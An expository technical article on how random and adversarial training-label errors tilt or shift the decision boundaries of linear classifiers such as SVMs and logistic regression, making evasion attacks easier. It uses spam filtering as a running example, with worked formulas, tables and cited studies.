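# Mislabelled training points and the vulnerability of linear classifiers to attack

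## Linear classifiers, wrong labels and attacks on inputs

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight, adding up the results and comparing the total with a threshold. Support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression are standard methods for learning the weights from labelled examples. Some of those labels are usually wrong, and wrong labels can move the boundary between the classes. The boundary may move closer to inputs that the classifier gets right, so that a smaller change to one of those inputs is enough to switch its predicted class. Researchers disagree about how often that happens and what prevents it, partly because most studies of wrong labels measure ordinary test error and few measure resistance to attack.

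Email spam filtering involves linear classifiers, wrong labels and attacks on inputs. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, describe a Google filter that learned from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons, using an algorithm based partly on logistic regression. About a decade later, Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, still listed a large linear classifier among the components of Gmail's filter. Users mislabel messages, and spammers both mislabel them on purpose and rewrite their own messages to get past the resulting filter.

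### The classifier and how it learns

A linear classifier has a list of weights w, one for each number in the input x, and a threshold b, which is a single number. It outputs the sign of w·x + b, with +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. For example, a toy filter might have two features, the number of times "prize" and "meeting" occur per hundred words, with w = (3, −4) and b = −1. A message with four occurrences of "prize" and one of "meeting" per hundred words scores 3·4 − 4·1 − 1 = 7, so the filter marks it as spam. The boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, which is a line in this case and a flat surface when there are more features. The direction of w determines the boundary's orientation, and b its position.

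To learn w and b, both methods compare each score with the label y on the training example, through the quantity m = y(w·x + b). It is positive when score and label agree. The ideal would be to minimise the number of disagreements, but that count jumps as w changes and is hard to minimise, so each method replaces it with a smooth or piecewise-linear loss:

- SVM, the hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)
- logistic regression, the logistic loss: ln(1 + exp(−m))

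When the toy message has its correct label, m = 7, the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is about 0.001. If somebody labels it legitimate, m becomes −7, the hinge loss rises to 8 and the logistic loss rises to about 7. Both losses grow roughly linearly the further a point lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary for its label.

Each learner then minimises the average loss over the n training examples plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

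(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ loss(mᵢ)

*Pegasos* (Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and colleagues) uses this form for the SVM. Using the logistic loss instead gives penalised logistic regression. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation, and λ is the penalty strength. The penalty normally excludes b.

Most SVM software sets the strength of the penalty with a different parameter, C. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, write the objective as ½‖w‖² + C Σ loss(mᵢ), with the losses summed instead of averaged. Dividing the averaged objective by λ gives this one, with C = 1/(λn), and leaves the best w and b unchanged. A small C is therefore a strong penalty. As scikit-learn's *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs* points out, the summed loss grows with every added example while the penalty does not. Two experiments that report the same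 C on training sets of different sizes have therefore not applied the same penalty. For example, C = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.01 with 1,000 examples and to λ = 0.0001 with 100,000.

### How labels go wrong

In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) cite error rates of 3 to 7% for people explicitly asked to sort spam from legitimate messages, compared with less than 0.5% for a logistic regression filter trained on accurate labels. They suspect that labels from a "report spam" button are even less accurate, because any message a user doesn't report is counted as legitimate.

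"Label noise" means wrong labels in the training data, whatever their cause. The simplest kind is uniform label noise, in which every label flips independently with the same probability η. This probability is below one half, since at one half the labels would carry no information. Accidental misclicks produce roughly this kind of noise. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls it random classification noise and describes its appeal as a benchmark, which probably explains why so much theory assumes it.

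Class-conditional noise has two flip probabilities, one for each true class, and arises wherever one mistake is easier to make than the other. Cormack and Kołcz compared volunteers' labels for 80,476 email messages with careful labels made by the organisers of a filtering contest. The volunteers labelled 3,596 of 34,208 legitimate messages as spam, about 10.5%, but only 1,939 of 46,268 spam messages as legitimate, about 4.2%. Theorists usually require the two rates to sum to less than one, which, as Diochnos notes, still allows one of them to exceed one half.

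In input-dependent noise, the flip probability varies with the example. Kolcz and Cormack (2009) found that errors in spam labels depend substantially on the content of the message. One common cause is that messages near the boundary are hard to label, because two of them can look almost alike and still belong to different classes. Theorists often limit this kind of noise by assuming that the flip probability stays below some bound under one half for every input, or that it approaches one half only for a small share of inputs. Feedback from real users can violate both assumptions. Taylor and colleagues describe a new spam campaign that fewer than half of its recipients report. If the unreported copies enter the training data as legitimate mail, most labels for that campaign are wrong, and adding more data labelled the same way does not help. Google's engineers used sampling heuristics to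 limit the problem.

In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, Sculley and Cormack (2008) modified spam filters in several ways to make them tolerate wrong labels. The modifications worked for uniform noise, but handling the errors of real users "remains a difficult challenge". Sculley and Cormack measured how well the filters sorted ordinary mail and did not test altered messages.

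Finally, in a label-flip attack, an attacker chooses which training labels to make wrong, up to a fixed number, to harm the resulting classifier. Xiao and colleagues point out that where a filter learns from its users, the attacker needs only an account that the filter protects. Bursztein writes that spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Diochnos would call this poisoning and keeps the word "noise" for processes in which chance decides which examples are open to tampering, even if an adversary then decides what to do with them. A guarantee against "malicious noise" in that sense therefore does not cover an attacker who selects the examples.

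### Harm in training and harm in use

A wrong label changes w and b during training, and the classifier then uses the altered values on every input. An evasion attack happens after training and leaves w and b unchanged. The attacker makes a small change to one input so that the classifier errs on it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several copies of an attachment, and who added an invisible first copy full of reputable domain names. The reader saw the same advertisement, but the filter received extra evidence that the email was legitimate.

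The two kinds of harm have mostly been studied separately, but wrong labels in training may also make evasion easier when the classifier is in use. They could increase the number of inputs the classifier gets wrong before any attack. They could also leave that number nearly unchanged but move the boundary closer to correctly classified inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would miss.

### The distance to the boundary

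For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives how much an attacker has to change an input. Suppose the classifier gets x right, so that m is positive, and the attacker adds a change δ. The score moves by w·δ, and the point reaches the boundary when the score has moved by m toward the wrong class. The attacker wants the smallest δ that does this, which depends on the norm used to measure the size of a change.

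Every norm has a dual norm, which is the largest value that w·δ can take over all changes δ of size one. Write it ‖w‖′. A change of size s can therefore move the score by at most s‖w‖′, and the best-aimed change of that size moves it by exactly that much. Reaching the boundary takes a movement of |w·x + b|, so the smallest sufficient change has size

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖′

Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed form of this kind to build a method for separating two sets of points, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves the version for attacks. For the toy filter and the message that scores 7, each of three common norms gives a different answer.

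| Size of the change | Dual norm of w | Value for w = (3, −4) | Distance | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | Euclidean length | 5 | 1.4 | 0.84 less "prize", 1.12 more "meeting" |
| Largest change to any one feature | Sum of absolute weights | 7 | 1 | 1 less "prize", 1 more "meeting" |
| Sum of absolute changes | Largest absolute weight | 4 | 1.75 | 1.75 more "meeting" |

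For a single linear classifier, changing the norm rescales every point's distance to the boundary by the same factor, so the order of the points stays the same. When two classifiers are compared, the choice of norm can determine which one seems easier to attack. Suppose one classifier has a single weight of 1 and another has 10,000 weights of 0.01 each. Both weight vectors have Euclidean length 1, so a point with score 1 lies at Euclidean distance 1 from either boundary. The largest-coordinate norm instead measures the largest change to any one feature, and distance under it depends on the sum of absolute weights, which is 1 for the first classifier and 100 for the second. An attacker who can change every feature therefore needs a change of 1 per feature against the first but only 0.01 against the second. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) warns that a classifier's weakness under the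 largest-coordinate norm need not carry over to other norms, especially when there are many features. If wrong labels spread small weights over many features, a study that uses the Euclidean norm may find little harm where a study that uses the largest-coordinate norm finds a great deal.

### Standard error and robust error

Standard error is the share of unaltered, correctly labelled test points that the classifier gets wrong. The test labels must be correct even when some training labels are wrong. Cormack and Kołcz calculate that a filter that misclassifies 0.5% of messages can appear to misclassify 5.5% to 6.5% if 6% of the test labels are wrong.

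Robust error is the share of test points that are already misclassified or that an attacker could cause to be misclassified with a change no larger than the attack budget ε, measured in a stated norm. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, set a point's distance to the boundary to zero if it is already misclassified, so robust error is the probability that this distance is at most ε. Equivalently, as *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) sets out, it is the standard error plus the share of correctly classified points that lie within ε of the boundary. The definition counts changes in both directions. In spam filtering, it includes legitimate messages that could be altered so that they go to the spam folder, although a spammer only wants spam to be classified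 as legitimate.

A classifier can have lower standard error than another but higher robust error. Suppose one filter misclassifies 20 of 1,000 test messages, and an attacker could make it misclassify another 130 within the budget. Its standard error is 2% and its robust error is 15%. If a second filter misclassifies 30 of the messages, and an attacker could make it misclassify another 40 within the budget, its standard error is 3% and its robust error is 7%. Evidence that label noise does not change standard error therefore does not show how it affects robust error.

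Neither error changes if w and b are both multiplied by the same positive number, because the sign of the score stays the same and the factor cancels in the distance formula. Doubling the toy filter to w = (6, −8) and b = −2 raises the message's score to 14 and the Euclidean length of w to 10, so the distance is still 1.4. The training objective does change, because the penalty quadruples and the hinge loss on the mislabelled copy of the message rises from 8 to 15. The size of w therefore affects which boundary the learner chooses, but not how easily an attacker can cross that boundary. Wrong labels that only shrink w and b by the same factor do no harm. To do harm, they must turn the boundary or shift it by changing b relative to the size of w. Turning is measured by tilt, the angle between the learned weight vector and the best one.

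### The competing views

Some hold that random label errors are mostly harmless because they weaken the evidence for the right boundary without favouring a different one, and enough data compensates for this. Others hold that a classifier flexible enough to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, must distort its boundary to do so, which leaves it vulnerable to attack even when its error on unperturbed inputs is low. A third view is that which labels are wrong matters more than how many, and its proponents cite published label-flip attacks such as those of Xiao and colleagues.

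Two further views concern the remedy. One is that regularisation protects against both harms, because a penalty on w limits the influence of any single label and also favours boundaries farther from the data. The other is that the learner should use a different loss, because the trouble comes from losses that grow without limit on badly mislabelled points. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a 2008 result of Long and Servedio that uniform label noise alone reduces linear classifiers with a broad class of convex losses to roughly random guessing.

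## How one wrong label moves the boundary, and when the move helps an attacker

The disagreement is about the combined effect of many wrong labels, which builds on how a single flip changes the learned weights. Suppose a learner has found the w that minimises its objective, and someone then flips the label of one training example from y to −y. The input x and the other n − 1 examples stay the same. How far does w move when the learner trains again, and does the move bring the boundary closer to inputs that the classifier gets right?

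### What the flip adds to the objective

Flipping the label turns the example's m into −m, so its share of the objective changes from loss(m)/n to loss(−m)/n. For the logistic loss the difference is simple, because ln(1 + exp(m)) = m + ln(1 + exp(−m)):

loss(−m) − loss(m) = m

The flip therefore adds exactly m/n to the objective for every w. Since m = y(w·x + b), this term is linear in w, with gradient yx/n. Minimising it pushes w in the direction −yx, away from agreement with the old label, with equal strength at every w.

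With the hinge loss, the push depends on m. If m lies between −1 and 1, the flip adds 2m/n to the loss, a term with slope 2yx/n. Outside that range, the hinge loss is flat for one of the two labels, so the slope is only yx/n.

### A limit on how far w can move

For now, hold b fixed, so that only w can respond. The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² makes the objective curve upward in every direction at a rate of at least λ. In symbols, if the minimum moves from w to w′, the gradient of the old objective must change between them by enough that

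(change in gradient)·(w′ − w) ≥ λ‖w′ − w‖²

The old gradient is zero at w. At w′ it must equal −yx/n, to cancel the slope that the flip added. The left side is therefore at most (‖x‖/n)‖w′ − w‖, and dividing through gives the limit for logistic regression:

‖w′ − w‖ ≤ ‖x‖/(λn) = C‖x‖

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) proves a general form of this step. The paper is about publishing a classifier without revealing any one person's record, which requires knowing how far one record can move the weights. Its lemma shows that adding any differentiable term to such an objective moves the minimum by at most the term's steepest slope divided by λ. For replacing a whole record, input and label together, the paper obtains a bound of 2/(λn) when no input is longer than 1. Flipping only the label in logistic regression can move the weights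 at most half that far.

For the SVM, the steeper slope doubles the limit to 2C‖x‖. The lemma does not apply directly, because the hinge loss has a corner at m = 1, and Chaudhuri and colleagues replace the loss with a smoothed version. An older result, from Bousquet and Elisseeff's *Stability and Generalization* (2002), works without smoothing. It shows that removing one example from an SVM's training set moves w by at most C‖x‖, in the notation used here. Flipping a label amounts to removing the example and adding it back with the opposite label, so it moves w by at most 2C‖x‖.

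The SVM's dual form confirms that flipping one label can move the weights only a limited distance. Xiao and colleagues write the learned weights as a combination of training examples, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where each αᵢ lies between 0 and C. Flipping one label changes that example's contribution, c, from αyx to −α′yx. Neither α nor α′ can exceed C, so c changes by at most 2C‖x‖. The other examples' α values readjust, but they can't make w move further than c does. This is because w minimises ½‖w − c‖² plus C times the other examples' losses, and the minimiser of an expression like that never moves further than c.

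Suppose the toy filter is an SVM with w = (3, −4), b fixed at −1 and C = 0.1, and its training set includes the spam message x = (4, 1), which scores 7. Because m is above 1, the SVM gives this message α = 0. If somebody labels it legitimate, α rises to 0.1. If no other α changes, w becomes (3, −4) − 0.1·(4, 1) = (2.6, −4.1). The weight vector turns by about 4.5°, and the message's score falls from 7 to 5.3. The message's Euclidean distance to the boundary falls from 1.4 to 1.09, so a spammer who sends the same message can get it past the filter with a change about a fifth smaller.

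The limits also give the minimum number of flips needed for a given tilt. Turning this w by 60° means moving it by at least 5·sin 60°, about 4.3. With messages no longer than this one, that takes at least 11 flips in logistic regression and at least six in an SVM. It may take many more, since the limits assume that every flip moves w in the same direction and that no other example offsets the movement.

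These limits depend on which penalty parameter stays constant as the training set grows. If λ is constant, a hundred times more data makes the limit a hundred times smaller, but if C is constant, the limit does not shrink. The limits also assume a fixed b, whereas a learner normally leaves b free and unpenalised. Bousquet and Elisseeff left b out of their analysis and described its inclusion as an open question. In the dual form, a free b requires the α values of the two labelled classes to have equal totals. Changing an example's label upsets this balance, so other examples' α values must change to restore it. One workaround is to give every input an extra feature that always equals 1 and use its weight as b. The penalty then covers b too, and the limits hold for w and b together, with ‖x‖ replaced by √(‖x‖² + 1).

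### A better estimate of the movement

The limit counts only the resistance that comes from the penalty. The other training examples resist too, since moving w raises their losses. For logistic regression, the usual estimate of the actual movement is

w′ − w ≈ −H⁻¹yx/n

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the penalised objective at w. It comes from a method that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted from statistics. The method treats the objective near its minimum as a quadratic bowl and calculates where the bottom of the bowl goes when one example changes. Koh and Liang worked out the case of a changed input and noted that analogous equations cover a changed label. *DIVINE* (2021) gives the derivation for labels. Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the function that logistic regression uses to turn scores into probabilities. The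 loss has gradient −σ(−m)yx under the old label and σ(m)yx under the new one. The difference is exactly yx, because σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1. No part of H is smaller than λ, so the estimate never exceeds the limit C‖x‖.

Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the resistance of the other training points. Many examples constrain w in directions where the data vary a lot, so flipping one label moves w only a little there, and much further in directions where the data vary little.

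For example, suppose a rare word occurs in only one training message, once per hundred words, and that message is spam wrongly labelled as legitimate. In an SVM, the word's weight comes entirely from that message and lies between −C and 0. The weight has no effect on results from a test set in which the word never occurs, but a spammer can still add the word to a message. With C = 0.1, cancelling a score of 7 would take at least 70 occurrences per hundred words, which is hardly practical. With C = 10, the weight could be as low as −10, so one occurrence per hundred words would be enough.

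### Why flipping differs from deleting

Most research on influential training examples studies the effect of deleting one. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang's estimate of the resulting change in w is −σ(−m)H⁻¹yx/n, where m is the example's margin. The estimate for flipping the label is larger by a factor of 1/σ(−m), which equals 1 + exp(m). Flipping therefore has twice the effect of deleting for an example on the boundary, and about 1,100 times the effect for an example with m = 7. When an example is confidently and correctly classified, its loss gradient is close to zero, so deleting it barely changes w. Flipping its label reverses the gradient and brings it close to its maximum size.

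Examples whose deletion has little effect can therefore be among the most harmful to mislabel. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, calculated the effects of deletion for logistic regression when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. On average, an example's influence fell with its distance from the boundary. The flip estimate does not fall in this way because it does not contain m. It grows with the length of x, and x tends to be longer for examples far from the boundary.

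The difference between deleting an example and flipping its label is larger for the SVM. An example with m above 1 has α = 0, so deleting it does not change the boundary. Flipping its label can raise α from 0 to C and move w by as much as C‖x‖, as happened in the toy filter.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, compared relabelling with removal in penalised logistic regression. For each of a set of test points, they searched for a small group of training examples that would change the classifier's prediction if relabelled, and another that would change it if removed. The table gives the average group sizes, with the removal figures taken from the better of two methods.

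| Data | Training examples | Relabelled | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 67 | 440 |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 139 | 637 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 49 | 412 |

Relabelling needed between a fifth and an eighth as many examples. These figures are approximate because the search relied on estimated influence. When Yang and colleagues relabelled the groups they had found and retrained the model, the prediction changed in 72% to 87% of cases on these datasets. They changed only training labels, not test points, so the comparison measures how easily relabelling changes a prediction, not how easily an evasion attack does.

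The estimates are accurate in some settings and much too small in others. Koh and Liang tested deletion on images of handwritten digits, with 55,000 training examples, and found that predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that the usual deletion estimate is often much too small when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples, or when the penalty is weak. One of their tests used a spam dataset with 3,294 features and 4,137 messages. In another, they added a mislabelled picture of a vehicle to the training set, and the usual method underestimated how much removing it would change the prediction for that picture. The estimate is too small because it ignores the fact that deleting an example also removes the resistance that example contributed. Their correction for logistic regression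 divides the estimate by 1 − h, where h measures how much of the resistance in the direction of x comes from that one example.

Flips do not need this correction. The logistic loss has the same second derivative at m and at −m, so flipping an example's label leaves its contribution to H unchanged. The flip estimate can still be wrong, and in the opposite direction, because H describes the objective only at the old w. In an extreme case, the model has no b, λ = 0.01, and the only training example has x = 1 and y = 1. Logistic regression then learns a weight of 3.36.

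| Change to the example | Estimated movement | Actual movement |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0.79 | 3.36 |
| Flip its label | 23.5 | 6.72 |

Dividing the deletion estimate by 1 − h gives 3.36, which is exactly right. The flip estimate is more than three times too large, because the objective is nearly flat at the old weight but curves much more strongly near zero, which the weight must cross to reach its new value. The limit ‖x‖/(λn) is 100, so it is even less informative. With a weak penalty and few examples, an attacker who relied on the flip estimate would expect a flip to do far more damage than it does.

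### Scale, shift and tilt

How far w moves does not determine whether the move helps an evasion attacker, because any change to w and b combines three changes that each affect the distance to the boundary differently.

A change of scale, such as doubling both w and b, is harmless, as the toy filter showed.

A shift changes b relative to the length of w, which slides the boundary without turning it. If the boundary slides by s towards one class, every correctly classified point in that class loses s of its Euclidean distance to the boundary (or ends up on the wrong side), while every correctly classified point in the other class gains s. A shift therefore makes one class easier to attack and the other harder. It can happen even when b stays the same, because shrinking w alone changes the ratio between them. Errors concentrated in one class are a natural cause, since they all push b in the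 same direction. In a spam filter, a shift helps spammers only if it moves the boundary towards spam.

A tilt turns w away from the best direction and can make both classes easier to attack at once. How much a single flip tilts w depends on where the example lies. The flip pushes w along −yx, and if the other examples constrain w equally in all directions, w moves that way too. The part of x parallel to w then changes only the length of w, while the perpendicular part turns it. The toy message x = (4, 1) has a component of 1.6 along w and 3.8 across it, so most of the push turns w.

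With many features, nearly all of the push can be sideways. Suppose an example consists of a class average of length 10 plus independent variation of size 1 in each of 10,000 features. The variation has a total length of about 100, almost all at right angles to the class average. Different examples vary in different directions, so the sideways pushes from randomly chosen flips partly cancel. An attacker can instead choose examples whose pushes add up.

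### How a tilt can raise robust error without showing in standard error

We can calculate the effect of a tilt exactly in a simple model. Let the two classes be equally common, with centres at μ and −μ, and let the points in each class be normally distributed around its centre with the same spread σ in every direction. (From here on, σ means this spread, not the logistic function.) The best weight vector for these classes points along μ, and the best b is zero. Suppose that the learned w makes an angle θ with μ and that b is still zero.

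For a point with label y, divide m by the length of w. The result is the point's Euclidean distance to the boundary, counted as negative if the classifier gets the point wrong. Its average is ‖μ‖cos θ, because only the part of μ that runs along w counts. It varies around that average with spread σ, whatever the angle, because the classes are round. The classifier errs when this signed distance falls below zero. Robust error is the probability that it is at most ε, as in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's definition. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t,

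standard error = Φ(−‖μ‖cos θ / σ)

robust error = Φ(−(‖μ‖cos θ − ε) / σ)

A tilt therefore has the same effect as moving the class centres closer to the boundary. In one example, ‖μ‖ = 10, σ = 1 and the attack budget is ε = 4.

| Tilt | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | below one in a trillion | about one in a billion |
| 30° | below one in a trillion | 0.00016% |
| 45° | below one in a trillion | 0.11% |
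| 60° | 0.00003% | 16% |
| 75° | 0.5% | 92% |

At 60° the centres are effectively 5 from the boundary instead of 10. Standard error is far higher in relative terms, but the classifier would still make only 0.3 errors on average in a test set of a million points, so nobody would notice the increase. The attacker, however, can succeed on about one point in six. At 75° the classifier still gets 99.5% of unaltered points right, but the attacker can succeed on nearly all of them.

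A shift can be just as hard to see as a tilt. If the boundary moves by 5 towards one class without tilting, that class has the same standard error and the same 16% robust error as in the 60° row, while the other class becomes almost impossible to attack within the budget.

The size of this gap depends on how far apart the classes are compared with their spread, and on how much of the distance the budget covers. The damage stays hidden at ‖μ‖ = 10, but at ‖μ‖ = 2 a tilt of 60° raises standard error from 2.3% to 16%, which any reasonable test would reveal. The model also takes the tilt as given. Whether wrong labels produce a tilt of 60° depends on how many there are, which examples carry them and how the learner responds, including how a strong penalty affects the direction of w.

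The choice of norm can widen the gap. If the attacker may change every feature by up to ε, the formula for robust error has ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖ in place of ε, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of absolute weights and ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length. Suppose there are 10,000 features and μ lies entirely along one of them. With no tilt, a budget of 0.04 per feature is negligible. If w tilts by 60°, with the weight on the other features spread evenly, the same budget is equivalent to a Euclidean budget of about 3.5, and robust error rises to about 6%. Standard error is the same as for any other 60° tilt.

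Yang and colleagues observed a related gap on real data, although they studied changes to training labels rather than to inputs. They flipped a growing share of the training labels, in steps of ten percentage points. With up to 30% of the labels flipped, the classifier's accuracy did not noticeably decline, but the number of further relabellings needed to change a prediction clearly fell. They did not measure distances to the boundary, which would have taken little computation with the distance formula, so their experiment does not show whether evasion also became easier.

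## The view that random label errors are mostly harmless

People who think random label errors are mostly harmless expect the sideways pushes from flipped labels to cancel almost completely as the training set grows. They can prove this for several learning methods when the label noise is uniform, and for some of these the proof covers robust error as well as standard error.

### Methods that keep the same boundary

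Suppose a learner simply picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels. This count is the 0–1 loss, because each example costs either 0 or 1. A classifier with standard error R disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the classifier errs and the label is right, which has probability (1 − η)R, or the classifier is right and the label is wrong, which has probability η(1 − R). The expected share of disagreements is therefore

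η + (1 − 2η)R

Since η is below one half, this share rises with R, so the classifier with the lowest standard error also has the fewest expected disagreements. Manwani and Sastry (2011) use this identity in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* to prove that uniform noise does not change which classifier is best. At η = 0.3, a classifier that errs on 2% of points disagrees with 30.8% of the labels, and one that errs on 5% disagrees with 32%. The worse classifier still disagrees with more labels, but the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.2. Diochnos points out that the ordering stays the same even if none of the available classifiers is perfect.

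Finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The identity also does not guarantee robustness to attacks. If there is a gap between the classes, many boundaries fit inside it with zero standard error. These boundaries all have the same 0–1 loss, with or without noise, but some pass much closer to the data than others and have higher robust error.

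Least squares has a stronger guarantee. It chooses w and b to minimise the average of (w·x + b − y)², and the labels affect the solution only through the averages of y and yx. Uniform noise multiplies the expected value of both averages by 1 − 2η, because it reverses each label's sign with probability η. With unlimited data, noise therefore multiplies both w and b by 1 − 2η, as Manwani and Sastry prove.

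Manwani and Sastry state their result for accuracy, but it extends to attacks, because rescaling a classifier does not change its robust error at any attack budget or in any norm. The result also holds with a penalty on w, because the penalised solution is still proportional to the same two averages. It does require the same flip rate everywhere, since noise concentrated in one region can tilt even the least-squares boundary.

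The mean classifier's weight vector is the average of label times input over the training set. *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) proves that uniform noise also multiplies this vector by 1 − 2η, whatever the distribution of the inputs. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) gives a condition under which a loss tolerates uniform noise. Some bounded losses meet this condition, but the hinge and logistic losses do not.

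### Logistic regression and SVMs on symmetric classes

Logistic regression and SVMs can still learn the right direction if the classes are symmetric enough. Take the previous section's model, with two equally common, round classes centred at μ and −μ. Suppose a weight vector points partly sideways, w = aμ + v, with v at right angles to μ. Its mirror image is aμ − v. The two weight vectors have the same expected loss because each class is its own mirror image and uniform label flips don't depend on position.

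Both losses are convex, so the loss at the average of two weight vectors is never more than the average of their losses. The average of w and its mirror image is aμ. Removing the sideways part therefore never raises the expected loss, and the best w points along μ at any noise rate below one half. The best b is zero by a similar argument, because swapping the two classes reverses its sign. If the classes are stretched but have the same covariance, a change of coordinates makes them round, and the argument still holds as long as the learner has no penalty.

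Zetterqvist, Jörnsten and Jonasson (2021), in *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularisation*, prove the result for unpenalised logistic regression. The learned weight vector points along Σ⁻¹μ at every flip rate below one half, where Σ is the covariance matrix of each class. They also show that noise makes the learned weight smaller when there is a single feature. When b is zero, shrinking the weight does not move the boundary, so neither standard nor robust error changes.

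Experiments on ordinary accuracy agree with this. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, trained logistic regression on two normally distributed classes and found that accuracy stayed close to the best possible until about half the labels were wrong. They also tested photographs from CIFAR-10N, a ten-class dataset labelled by people. They passed the photographs through DINOv2, an image network that learned its features without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the output by logistic regression. Trained on the worst set of labels, about 40% of them wrong, the classifier got 95.71% of the correctly labelled test images right.

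Human errors are not uniform, so the uniform-noise theorems do not explain this result. Zhu and colleagues offer another explanation. They estimate that a wrong class is the most likely label for at most about 4% of the images. For the rest, the correct class is still the most common label among similar images, even if many individual labels are wrong. The noise did some harm, since the error was about 4.3%, compared with 1.3% when the researchers trained on labels combined from several annotators. They did not test altered images.

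If one class is more common, the mirror argument still fixes the direction of w, but the argument about b fails and the boundary can shift. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, calculated the shift for linear discriminant analysis. This method fits a normal distribution to each class, with a shared covariance, and places the boundary where the two classes are equally likely. Under uniform noise, its boundary stays parallel to the best one but is usually shifted away from it.

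In one example from Cannings and colleagues, 90% of the points belong to a class centred at −1 along the first feature and 10% to a class centred at 1, with a spread of 1 in both classes. When 30% of labels flip, only about a fifth of the points labelled as the rare class belong to it. The table applies their formula for unlimited data and adds an attack budget of 0.5 in Euclidean length.

| | Clean labels | 30% noise |
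|---|---|---|
| Position of the boundary | 1.10 | 2.02 |
| Standard error | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Robust error, all points | 12.2% | 9.9% |
| Robust error, rare class only | 73% | 94% |

Overall robust error falls because the boundary moves away from the common class. But if the rare class is spam, the share of spam that gets through, either as it is or after a change within the budget, rises from 73% to 94%.

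### Three points that break the guarantee

Real classes are rarely symmetric, and an example from Manwani and Sastry shows what can go wrong as a result. It has three inputs on a line, 5, 10 and 11, with correct labels −, − and +. Any boundary between 10 and 11 classifies all three correctly. Manwani and Sastry flip each label with probability 0.3 and calculate which boundary minimises the expected loss, so the result does not depend on an unlucky sample.

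Under the hinge loss, the boundary moves from 10.43 to 8, and the classifier gets the input 10 wrong. This happens because the input 5 lies far from the boundary. A boundary halfway between 10 and 11 needs a slope of 2 to give both inputs a hinge loss of zero when their labels are right. The input 5 then scores −11, so its hinge loss is zero when its label is right but 12 when the label is wrong. Summed over the three points, the expected loss is 4.8. A boundary at 8 with a slope of 1/3 has an expected loss of only 2.47, because all the scores stay small. Any boundary that does not put 10 on the wrong side has an expected loss of at least 2.52, so minimizing the expected loss misclassifies 10.

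For logistic regression, Manwani and Sastry fixed the slope at 1 and let only the threshold vary. The boundary moved from 10.51 to 9.86, again on the wrong side of 10. Logistic regression normally fits the slope as well, which changes the outcome.

| Method | Boundary with clean labels | Boundary with 30% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 10.43 | 8 |
| Logistic loss, slope fixed at 1 | 10.51 | 9.86 |
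| Logistic loss, free slope | approaches 10.5 | 10.17 |
| Least squares | 10.14 | 10.14 |

With a free slope, logistic regression still classifies all three points correctly, so its standard error stays at zero, but the distance from the input 10 to the boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Before the noise, an attacker with a budget of 0.25 could not change any of the three predictions. The attacker can now change one, so robust error rises from zero to one third, even though there is no shortage of data.

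The noisy logistic boundary ends up close to the least-squares boundary for a reason. Noise makes large scores expensive, so the learner keeps them small, and near zero the logistic loss is almost a parabola:

ln(1 + exp(−m)) ≈ ln 2 − m/2 + m²/8

Minimising a parabola of this kind gives the same boundary as least squares, so noisy logistic regression approaches least squares as η approaches one half. The least-squares boundary does not depend on η. Whether this hurts depends on how good that boundary is, and here it lies only 0.14 from the nearest point even when every label is correct.

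Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate their result, mentioned earlier, that uniform noise can reduce linear classifiers to guessing. The result covers smooth convex losses that never rise as m grows and that approach zero for large m. This includes the logistic loss but not the hinge loss, which is not smooth because it has a corner. For any loss the result covers and any uniform noise rate between zero and one half, they construct a distribution on three points that a linear classifier can separate with a margin, but the classifier that minimises the expected noisy loss has a standard error of 50%.

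*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) examines a larger version of the problem, in which all the features agree with the label in some examples, but only a narrow majority agree in others. A majority vote of the features classifies every example correctly. When labels flip, the learner settles on a worse rule than the majority vote, again partly because of large scores. The mislabelled examples with large margins influence the learner strongly, while each narrow-majority example influences it only weakly.

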